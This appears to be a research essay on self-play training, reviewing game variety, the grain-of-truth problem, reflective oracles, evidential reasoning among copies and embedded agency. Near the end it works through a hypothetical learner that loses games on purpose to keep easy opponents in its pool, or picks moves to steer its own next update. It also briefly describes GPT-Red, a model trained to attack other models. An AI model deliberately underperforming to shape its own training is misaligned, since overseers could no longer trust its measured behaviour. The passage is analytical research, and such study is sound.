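A 4B model first learned to imitate games that a larger model played against itself. This raised its average score on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5, compared with 60.6 after the same amount of training on SPIRAL's three games. Self-play on the new games then added another 2.4 points. For three other models, self-play added 0.3 to 2.8 points.

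A greater variety of games helped, but the direct evidence comes from imitation rather than self-play. With the number of recorded games held constant, the average score rose from 59.1 with 4 types of game to 63.5 with 23. In self-play, greater variety made SPIRAL's separate baselines unreliable because the learner met each variant too rarely to estimate its average result well. Scores peaked early, then fell below their starting point. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the baseline partly from other games with similar rules or sizes, which raised the final score from 62.7 to 64.9.

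GAMESMITH has something like a strict gate and takes its rewards from the rules of each game, so its success fits Pu and colleagues' account. But the model that invents the games earns no reward for making them difficult and does not learn from the results, so GAMESMITH does not show that a proposer would keep its proposals varied if it were being trained.

Variety can also come from the opponents. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in other models while a varied population of defenders learned to resist it. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training against several defenders with different strengths gave it a reason to look for each one's weakness. A test with nine defenders suggested that the attacker adapted to each, although those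 defenders were frozen, so they weren't learning in response.

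## Theories of agents whose world contains their equals

A self-play learner finds out how its copy behaves by playing against it, while an ideal Bayesian agent has to predict the copy's behavior. It starts with a list of hypotheses about the world, gives each a probability and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. The agent can count on learning how its copy behaves only if the list includes a world containing that copy.

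### Why AIXI leaves itself out

AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and it gives higher prior probabilities to environments with shorter programs. If the true environment is among them, AIXI's predictions converge to the truth, and the prior probability of that environment limits the total expected error over the entire future. If that probability is 1/1,000, the error is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, but if it is zero, there is no limit.

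AIXI's list of possible environments does not include one that contains another AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains. A program can approximate AIXI's predictions from below, but not its choices. Choosing between two actions requires determining which has the higher value, and approximations from below never settle this, because the value that looks lower may still rise.

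A more general obstacle appears in matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. A player that learns to beat every opponent that follows a deterministic program cannot itself be such a program, because an opponent could run the same program, see the next move and choose the winning side every time.

### The grain-of-truth problem

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. Each player must know its own payoffs, see everyone's moves and meet the "grain of truth" condition, which requires it to give positive probability to the strategies that the others actually use.

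The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that lets every player give positive probability to the strategies the others actually play. Each player assigns probabilities to the strategies in the class and plays a best response to those beliefs. That best response must also belong to the class, or the other players would give it no probability.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe a small class of strategies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round, or until another player defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects the opponent to start defecting in round 10 may do best to start in round 9, and that strategy is also in the class. But the class covers only one game and leaves out even tit-for-tat.

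Adding strategies to a class one at a time doesn't solve the problem. If player 2 adds player 1's best response to its class, player 2's beliefs change, and its own best response may change too. That new best response may be missing from player 1's class, and adding it there can change player 1's best response. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member a positive probability.

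John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that, in games like repeated matching pennies, no class can meet four conditions at once:

- Players learn to predict each other's moves.
- The class is closed under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy that randomises, the class has a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the first gives at least some minimum probability.
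- Every player always has a nearly best response within the class.

To see how these conditions conflict, suppose the player who wants the coins to match uses a deterministic best response from the class. Swapping heads and tails in that strategy's output gives a second strategy that is also in the class. If the opponent uses the second strategy, the coins never match, even though the first player was supposed to learn to predict the opponent and win.

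### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduces an oracle that answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle. Each question is whether a given program M outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

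The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above ½, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below ½, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. The only consistent probability is ½, where the oracle can answer by tossing a fair coin.

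An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, whose expected utilities u(0) and u(1) lie between 0 and 1. It asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ [1 + u(1) − u(0)]

This is greater than ½ exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no.

In matching pennies, player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. Let a and b be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads. With heads as action 1, a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0, the formula gives b for player 1 and 1 − a for player 2. If b were above ½, player 1 would always choose heads, player 2 would then always choose tails, and b would be 0. If b were below ½, the same reasoning would make it 1. So b must be ½, and a similar argument shows that a must be ½ too. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and all the randomness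 in it comes from the oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. The choice of oracle therefore determines in advance which equilibrium the agents play.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, extended this approach to agents that learn over time. Their hypotheses are environments that a program with access to a reflective oracle can compute. As Leike (2016) shows in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a Bayesian agent with these hypotheses has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, found that the 2016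 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their own solution has four steps:

1. The class contains every strategy that a program with the oracle can compute. If a program sometimes runs forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability to its possible moves, so every program defines a complete strategy.
2. The class also contains a mixture that gives some weight to every strategy in it. A player can use this mixture to predict an unknown opponent.
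3. The game and these predictions together form an environment whose probabilities a program with the oracle can estimate to any accuracy.
4. The player compares its actions by asking the oracle, which also resolves exact ties. A program with the oracle can therefore carry out the best response, so the best response belongs to the class.

The class avoids Nachbar's result by violating his third condition. It contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the likely action of the t-th program on the list and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is one of these programs, so each differs from this strategy in at least one round.

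Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection in 2001. Players of matching pennies randomise only if both moves have exactly the same expected payoff, and small random changes to the payoffs almost always destroy such ties. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class excludes payoffs with arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to create exact ties. The result therefore depends on the oracle to create these ties as well as to let the players predict each other.

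Kalai and Lehrer's theorem covers only known games. In an unknown game, a Bayesian agent may never try an action it wrongly believes is disastrous. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis from its current beliefs, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. They prove that the probability that each player is using a nearly best response then approaches 1.

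Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. All players must also share one oracle, an assumption Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for humans.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents described so far make predictions about their environment. Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google, who wrote *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that also predict their own actions. Each of their hypotheses, called a universe, describes the agent and its environment together. If h is the history so far, the agent predicts its next observation e after action a as

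ρ(e | h, a) = Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a)

The sum runs over all universes λ, and w is the agent's current belief in each. The agent treats the action it is about to take as evidence about which universe it is in, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent would use w(λ | h), which doesn't depend on that action. The difference matters only if the agent's beliefs about its own policy and about the environment are linked, for example because it suspects that another player runs the same program.

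In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the standard test, an agent plays one round against what may be an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent assigns probability α to the opponent being a copy that will make the same move, and otherwise expects an unrelated player who cooperates with probability q.

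Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes. The agent's move does not affect the opponent's, so the agent uses the same probability, q, that the opponent cooperates when evaluating either option. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the agent should expect after learning that it has taken that action. If the agent learns that it has cooperated, it should expect a copy to have cooperated too.

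| Action | Expected payoff, causal | Expected payoff, evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2q | 2α + 2(1 − α)q |
| Defect | 1 + 2q | 1 + 2(1 − α)q |

An agent that reasons causally defects, because defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does. An agent that reasons evidentially expects cooperating to earn 2α − 1 more than defecting, where α is the probability it assigns to the other player being a copy, so it cooperates if it thinks a copy is more likely than not. Two agents that are certain they are copies of each other therefore earn 2 each if they reason evidentially and 1 each if they reason causally.

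Agents can also come to believe during play that they are copies of each other. Suppose two identical agents play repeatedly, care only about the current round and start with a probability of α = 0.3 that the other is a copy. They defect in round 1. If half of the policies in their prior, by weight, would have defected, the matching moves raise this probability to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × ½), or 46%. They defect again in round 2. If a quarter of the policies would have defected both times, the probability rises to 63%, so both agents cooperate from round 3 on. An impostor could exploit such an agent only once, because one round with different moves rules out an exact copy.

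Whether the agents cooperate depends on the prior. If policies that always defect against a defector make up a tenth of the prior's weight, the agents start cooperating only if α is above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Meulemans and colleagues justify a high α by Occam's razor, since describing two identical agents takes roughly half as much information as describing two different agents of the same complexity.

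### Is one's own choice evidence?

Causal decision theorists object that an action can be good news without causing a good result. In a standard example, a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Deciding not to smoke would be good news about one's genes, but it would not change them. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1981 that evidential reasoning amounts to managing the news. In the twin dilemma, the agent gets 1 more by defecting, whether the copy cooperates or defects.

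Defenders of evidential reasoning usually reply that evidential reasoners end up richer when they meet their copies. A causal theorist can accept this and still hold that it only shows that being the cooperating type is an advantage. The dispute matters less to a developer who sets the weights of both copies, because that choice causes both moves. A causal theorist can therefore also recommend weights that make the copies cooperate.

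A second difficulty is what an agent should believe about actions it never takes. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, as Meulemans and colleagues define it, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, with its actions counted as evidence, and those beliefs match what actually happens. Mutual cooperation in the one-round dilemma qualifies if each agent believes "if I defected, my copy would defect too". Since neither defects, nothing contradicts this belief.

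The agent defines such a belief by giving defection a tiny probability and letting it shrink to zero. If that probability is on both players defecting, the agent expects a payoff of 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. If it is on the agent defecting alone, the agent expects 3 and defects. Embedded equilibrium removes this choice by giving all agents the same assumptions about how their policies depend on each other. For example, the designer of a self-play system might require both players to share a policy. Cooperation is then an equilibrium because the copy is assumed to follow any deviation.

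The table summarises what the two papers prove about long-run play.

| Agents | Game | Long-run result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian players | Known, repeated, all moves visible | Close to an approximate Nash equilibrium | Shared reflective oracle |
| Thompson samplers | Unknown | Nearly best responses | Shared reflective oracle |
| Self-predicting agents | Known, repeated, all moves visible | Approximate subjective embedded equilibrium | Grain of truth; every history has positive probability |
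| Self-predicting agents with the same prior | Known, repeated, all moves visible | Close to an approximate embedded equilibrium | As in the row above |

Meulemans and colleagues also construct classes of universes that satisfy the grain of truth, using either reflective oracles or a new device called a reflective universal inductor. Both devices again require all agents to share one component that no program can compute. The two groups thus prove that mutual prediction is consistent in principle. However, any practical approximation will probably violate the grain of truth, and nobody knows how much of the benefit would survive.

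Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents see only part of what happens and have to learn the rewards, any set of deterministic policies forms a subjective embedded equilibrium under suitable beliefs, such as the belief that every alternative would be disastrous. Subjective equilibria therefore exclude very little in this setting. Cooperation also doesn't require evidential reasoning here. An ordinary Bayesian agent can cooperate because it suspects that the environment copies its moves, a false belief about causes that leads to the same behaviour as evidential reasoning.

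### Cooperation from a similarity signal

Copies can also cooperate without evidential reasoning if each can observe how similar the other is to itself. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022), two people each submit a policy to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. Before moving, each policy receives a number that measures how much the two policies differ.

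In the simplest version, each player's policy is a threshold θ. The player receives a number equal to |θ₁ − θ₂| plus random noise between 0 and 1, and cooperates if that number is at most θ. Each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 4 and the cooperator 0.

If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9. The difference of 0.1 now counts against it twice, so its policy defects 20% of the time, while player 2's defects 10% of the time. In this game, defecting always adds 1 point to a player's own score, and the opponent's defection always subtracts 3. Player 1 therefore gains 0.2 points and loses 0.3, so lowering the threshold leaves it 0.1 points worse off.

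Mutual cooperation is an ordinary Nash equilibrium between the people who submit the policies. A causal decision theorist can accept it, because changing one's policy changes the measure of difference that the other policy receives. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with a suitable measure, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff its opponent cannot prevent it from getting.

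Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and occurs whenever both thresholds are zero or below. In experiments with more complex policies, randomly initialised learners that took turns responding to each other usually ended up defecting, but learners first trained to cooperate with copies and defect against random policies reached partial cooperation.

### How self-play avoids the problem

Practical self-play needs neither an oracle nor a similarity signal, because the copy runs as a separate process. The computer evaluates the network once for each side, and the learner receives the copy's moves through the game like any other observation. With enough games, the learner can estimate which of its own moves lead to good results without a hypothesis that describes the copy.

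AlphaZero predicts its opponent during search, but it avoids an infinite regress because the imagined opponent never runs a full search of its own.

This shortcut has a drawback when the copy changes. A Bayesian agent with a grain of truth could learn to anticipate how the other player will change as it learns, whereas an ordinary self-play learner finds out how an update has changed its opponent only by playing the new version.

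## Does training against copies break the Cartesian boundary?

A self-play learner can treat its copy as part of the environment, but this may be inaccurate. The literature on embedded agency seems to contain little direct discussion of self-play. *Embedded Agency* comes closest, with the point that copies can leave an agent without clear input and output channels, but its example is two robots, not a stored opponent in a training pool.

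When the copies are frozen snapshots, whether the Cartesian boundary holds depends on whether we consider one episode, a whole training run or the use of the finished policy. It holds within an episode. Over a run, the environment depends on the learner's policy, but that alone does not make the learner an embedded agent.

### The case that the boundary holds

Han and colleagues write that once the system has drawn an opponent, the learner can treat that opponent as "part of the environment's dynamics", so single-agent algorithms apply. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) make the same point about any opponent with a fixed policy. Both add that real opponents may change their policies as they learn.

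*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs this environment from a game for several agents by fixing the policies of all but one and averaging over everything that the remaining agent doesn't see. The result is an ordinary environment, which gives the probability of each observation after each action. For example, suppose two copies of a policy that always chooses heads play matching pennies, and the first player gets a reward of 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. The first player's environment then gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A coin glued to the table heads up would create the same environment, so it makes no difference that the opponent is a copy.

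A snapshot also cannot respond to the learner's current weights, because it runs only the old ones. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, study environments that simulate the agent and so can respond to what it would do. Such an environment could reward a chess program for the move it would have made in a position that never arose. The learner can influence a snapshot only by making moves, and no legal move can reach the optimiser or the files that store the weights.

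Treating the copy as part of the environment also works well in practice, at least in zero-sum games such as chess and Go. This shows only that the assumption did little harm in these games, since a learning rule can succeed even when it relies on a false assumption.

### The case that it fails

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that standard reinforcement learning relies on an "invalid stationarity assumption" when other agents are learning too. The learner improves its policy using past data, but its future opponents will behave differently. Meulemans and colleagues also reject the idea that an agent's policy is separate from the world it predicts. Their argument is about agents that learn side by side, so applying it to snapshots is an extrapolation.

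In ordinary reinforcement learning, the true environment stays the same whichever learning algorithm the developers choose. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this is no longer true when the agent is part of the world it predicts. In self-play, the environment also depends on the algorithm, because a larger step size changes the learner's snapshots and therefore the opponents it meets later in the run.

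A defender of the boundary could reply that a fixed environment can imitate a whole self-play run. The environment would record every game and run the same training program on the record, with the same starting weights and random numbers. It could then produce every snapshot without access to the learner, and the learner would meet the same opponents as in self-play. The two setups differ only if the developers change the learner, because in self-play its opponents change too, while the imitation still trains them with the old program. Both descriptions agree about everything that happens in the original run, but developers who want to compare learning algorithms need the self-play description.

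The opponent is also as complex as the learner, since a snapshot has the same number of weights. The learner therefore has no room to store an exact model of it alongside its own policy. It can use its own network as the model, as AlphaZero does, but that suits only a copy of the current network, and a league may contain hundreds of older snapshots.

Similar agents tend to make similar choices. According to Meulemans and colleagues, agents may be similar because they have a common origin or because they arrived separately at the same solution to a task. Snapshots of one learner have a common origin, so the learner's own choice could be evidence about what a snapshot will do.

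### What a choice reveals about a copy

How much the agent can learn from its choice depends on what it already knows. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agent thinks its own cooperation rate is equally likely to be 90% or 10%.

The table compares three opponents. The old snapshot has the agent's habits with probability ½, and otherwise it is equally likely to have either set. Meulemans and colleagues measure similarity by the mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment, which is listed in the table as shared information.

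| Opponent | Shared information | Chance it cooperates if the agent cooperates | Chance it cooperates if the agent defects | Expected payoff for cooperating | Expected payoff for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 bit | 82% | 18% | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| Old snapshot | 0.19 bits | 66% | 34% | 1.32 | 1.68 |
| Snapshot known to cooperate 90% of the time | 0 bits | 90% | 90% | 1.80 | 2.80 |

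An agent that treats its choice as evidence would cooperate with the exact copy but defect against either snapshot. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies and that this control falls sharply as similarity decreases, but they leave open how this would work.

The last row shows that a common origin stops mattering once the agent knows how the opponent behaves. A learner that has played thousands of games against the same snapshot may be close to this case. Knowing one's own policy has a similar effect. If an agent knows that it and its copy each cooperate 90% of the time, and they randomise independently, its own move gives it no information about the copy's move.

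A copy in the environment changes the agent's reasoning only if the agent believes that its policy and the copy's behaviour are linked. Standard self-play algorithms do not represent such beliefs.

### Four difficulties at three time scales

Demski and Garrabrant list four difficulties for embedded agents. The table applies each one to a learner that trains against frozen snapshots. The entries are inferences from Demski and Garrabrant's descriptions.

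| Difficulty | One episode | Training run | Use after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No well-defined input and output channels | Absent | Partly present, because snapshots carry the policy into the environment | Can arise if the agent meets copies or others predict its policy |
| Smaller than its environment | Present, since the opponent alone is as large as the agent | Present, and grows with the pool | Present in almost any real setting |
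| Reasons about itself and improves itself | Usually absent, since the weights are fixed | The optimiser improves the agent, but the agent does not choose the changes | Depends on the agent's abilities |
| Made of the same parts as its environment | The opponent is a similar network, but neither can alter the other | Snapshots turn old versions of the agent into parts of its environment | True of any physical computer |

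Several of these difficulties would exist without copies. A backgammon program that trains against a single fixed opponent may also be smaller than its environment and have its weights changed by an optimiser. A snapshot running as a separate program isn't part of the learner, so it doesn't create the risk that an agent's own parts pursue other aims. The imagined opponent in AlphaZero's search comes closer to creating this risk, because it chooses moves that are bad for the program running it, but those choices affect only the search's estimates.

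Copying does add a new way across the boundary. In the standard picture, only actions pass from the agent to the environment. When the system stores a snapshot of the learner as a future opponent, the whole policy becomes part of the environment, including its responses to positions the learner has never met. This happens between games, and the learner doesn't control it.

After training, how embedded an agent is depends more on where it operates than on how it learned. A chess program trained entirely by self-play doesn't face its copy when it plays a human. Meulemans and colleagues expect developers to deploy vast numbers of agents built on shared foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots. These agents may have to predict their copies even if they never trained against them.

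### From old snapshots to recognised copies

An agent's action can cause an opponent's behaviour, provide evidence about it, or both. The table shows which of these applies in five cases, assuming that players take turns. If both players move at once, the agent's current action cannot cause the opponent's current move in any of these cases.

| Opponent | What the agent's present action can cause | Whether the action is evidence about the opponent |
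|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot | Its replies in this game | Weak evidence, until the agent knows its habits |
| Current weights | Its replies and, after the next update, its policy | Strong evidence if the agent is unsure of its own policy |
| Concurrent learner | Its replies and, once it has learned from the game, its policy | Weak evidence, unless the two have a common origin or similar solutions |
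| Opponent that the agent can infer is a copy | Its replies in this game, and later its policy if it keeps learning | Strong evidence, which the agent can use when it chooses |
| Old snapshot in a pool that depends on results | Its replies and, later, which snapshots the agent meets | Weak evidence, as for any old snapshot |

The fourth case is the strongest candidate for embedded agency, because the agent can use its own reasoning to predict the opponent's. This is possible even with frozen weights, since an agent with memory can learn about its opponent during a game, as agents in the mixed-pool experiments did.

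In the last case, the agent's actions affect its future opponents, but the learning rule usually ignores this. Suppose a pool contains two snapshots, an easy one that the agent can always beat and a hard one that it beats 20% of the time. The system draws each snapshot in proportion to how often it beats the agent, as in AlphaStar's default scheme with the exponent p set to 1. The agent then meets only the hard snapshot and wins 20% of its games. If it deliberately lost 30% of its games against the easy one, the weights would be 0.3 for the easy snapshot and 0.8 for the hard one. It would then meet the easy snapshot 27% of the time and win 34% of its games.

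AlphaStar's learners had no incentive to do this because their returns ended with each game. An agent rewarded for its results over the whole run would have one. This is an ordinary causal effect that a longer episode would include, and it would exist even if the two opponents were unrelated to the agent.

### Dependence without embeddedness

The most defensible position is that frozen snapshots make the environment depend on the policy without making the agent embedded. Nobody seems to have defended it in these terms, but it fits the framework of Bell and colleagues, in which the transition and reward functions take the agent's policy as an input, along with the state and the action. The agent still observes states and chooses actions, and every policy still has a definite expected return. Aryal and colleagues similarly describe such problems as challenging the assumption that the environment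 is fixed independently of the policy. An agent can violate that assumption and still have clear inputs and outputs.

A snapshot adds a delay to this dependence. In Bell and colleagues' version of the Death in Damascus puzzle, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo. Death knows the traveller's policy and chooses each city with the same probability as the traveller does. The traveller gets 10 for avoiding Death and 0 otherwise, so the best policy is to toss a coin, which earns 5 on average.

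Suppose Death uses a snapshot from a time when the traveller chose Damascus 70% of the time. Going to Aleppo then earns 7 on average. If the next snapshot is of a policy that always chooses Aleppo, the traveller can return to Damascus and earn 10. A traveller who switches cities each time the snapshot updates stays one version ahead and always escapes, though a Death that knew the latest policy would catch this traveller every time. Each round is an ordinary decision against a fixed opponent, but over many rounds the traveller's policy determines where Death goes.

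Demski and Garrabrant raise a problem for any framework that assigns a return to each policy. Anyone who imagines putting different agents into a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else. An agent inside the world cannot simply observe how its environment depends on it. In self-play, however, the developers are outside the game. They can replace one policy with another and measure the results, and the optimiser also changes the weights from outside. The objection applies more strongly to a deployed agent that has to work out for itself how its copies will behave.

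Abram Demski's idea of logical time poses a different challenge. In *Logical Time*, an agent predicts the outcome of a game by looking at similar, smaller games, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. Every game then counts as one round in a longer series, so agents can play tit-for-tat even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A snapshot resembles a player who has had less time to think, although this comparison is a reconstruction. The learner can adapt to the snapshot, but the snapshot's weights are fixed, so it cannot reward or punish its successors for their later choices unless it predicts them.

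### What would count against this position

One test would be to train an agent on one-round dilemmas until it can accurately predict a particular snapshot's choices, and then tell it in some games that the opponent is its copy and in others that the opponent is an unrelated program. The opponent would behave the same way under both labels. An agent that treats the snapshot as an ordinary part of the environment has no reason to respond to the label. If the agent cooperated more with the supposed copy, and had not done so before training, that would suggest that training against snapshots had taught it to treat its own choice as evidence of the opponent's.

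Language models may have learned about copies and dilemmas from human writing, so it is important to compare their behaviour before and after self-play. GPT-5.2 behaved differently when researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, but the experiment did not test whether self-play caused the difference. GPT-5.2 also lacked reliable knowledge of how its partner would behave.

A learner that lost games on purpose to keep easy opponents in the pool, or chose moves for their effect on its own next update, would also be evidence against the position. Its training process would then be part of the world it tries to influence. To test for the first behaviour, researchers could select opponents at random instead of by results and see whether the learner stopped losing on purpose.

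Cooperation between copies would not be enough to show that training had broken the Cartesian boundary. *Self-Play q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, self-play leads simple value-based learners to a cooperative strategy called Pavlov instead of constant defection. A Pavlov player repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. These learners estimate only the values of actions, so copies can learn to cooperate without recognising each other.
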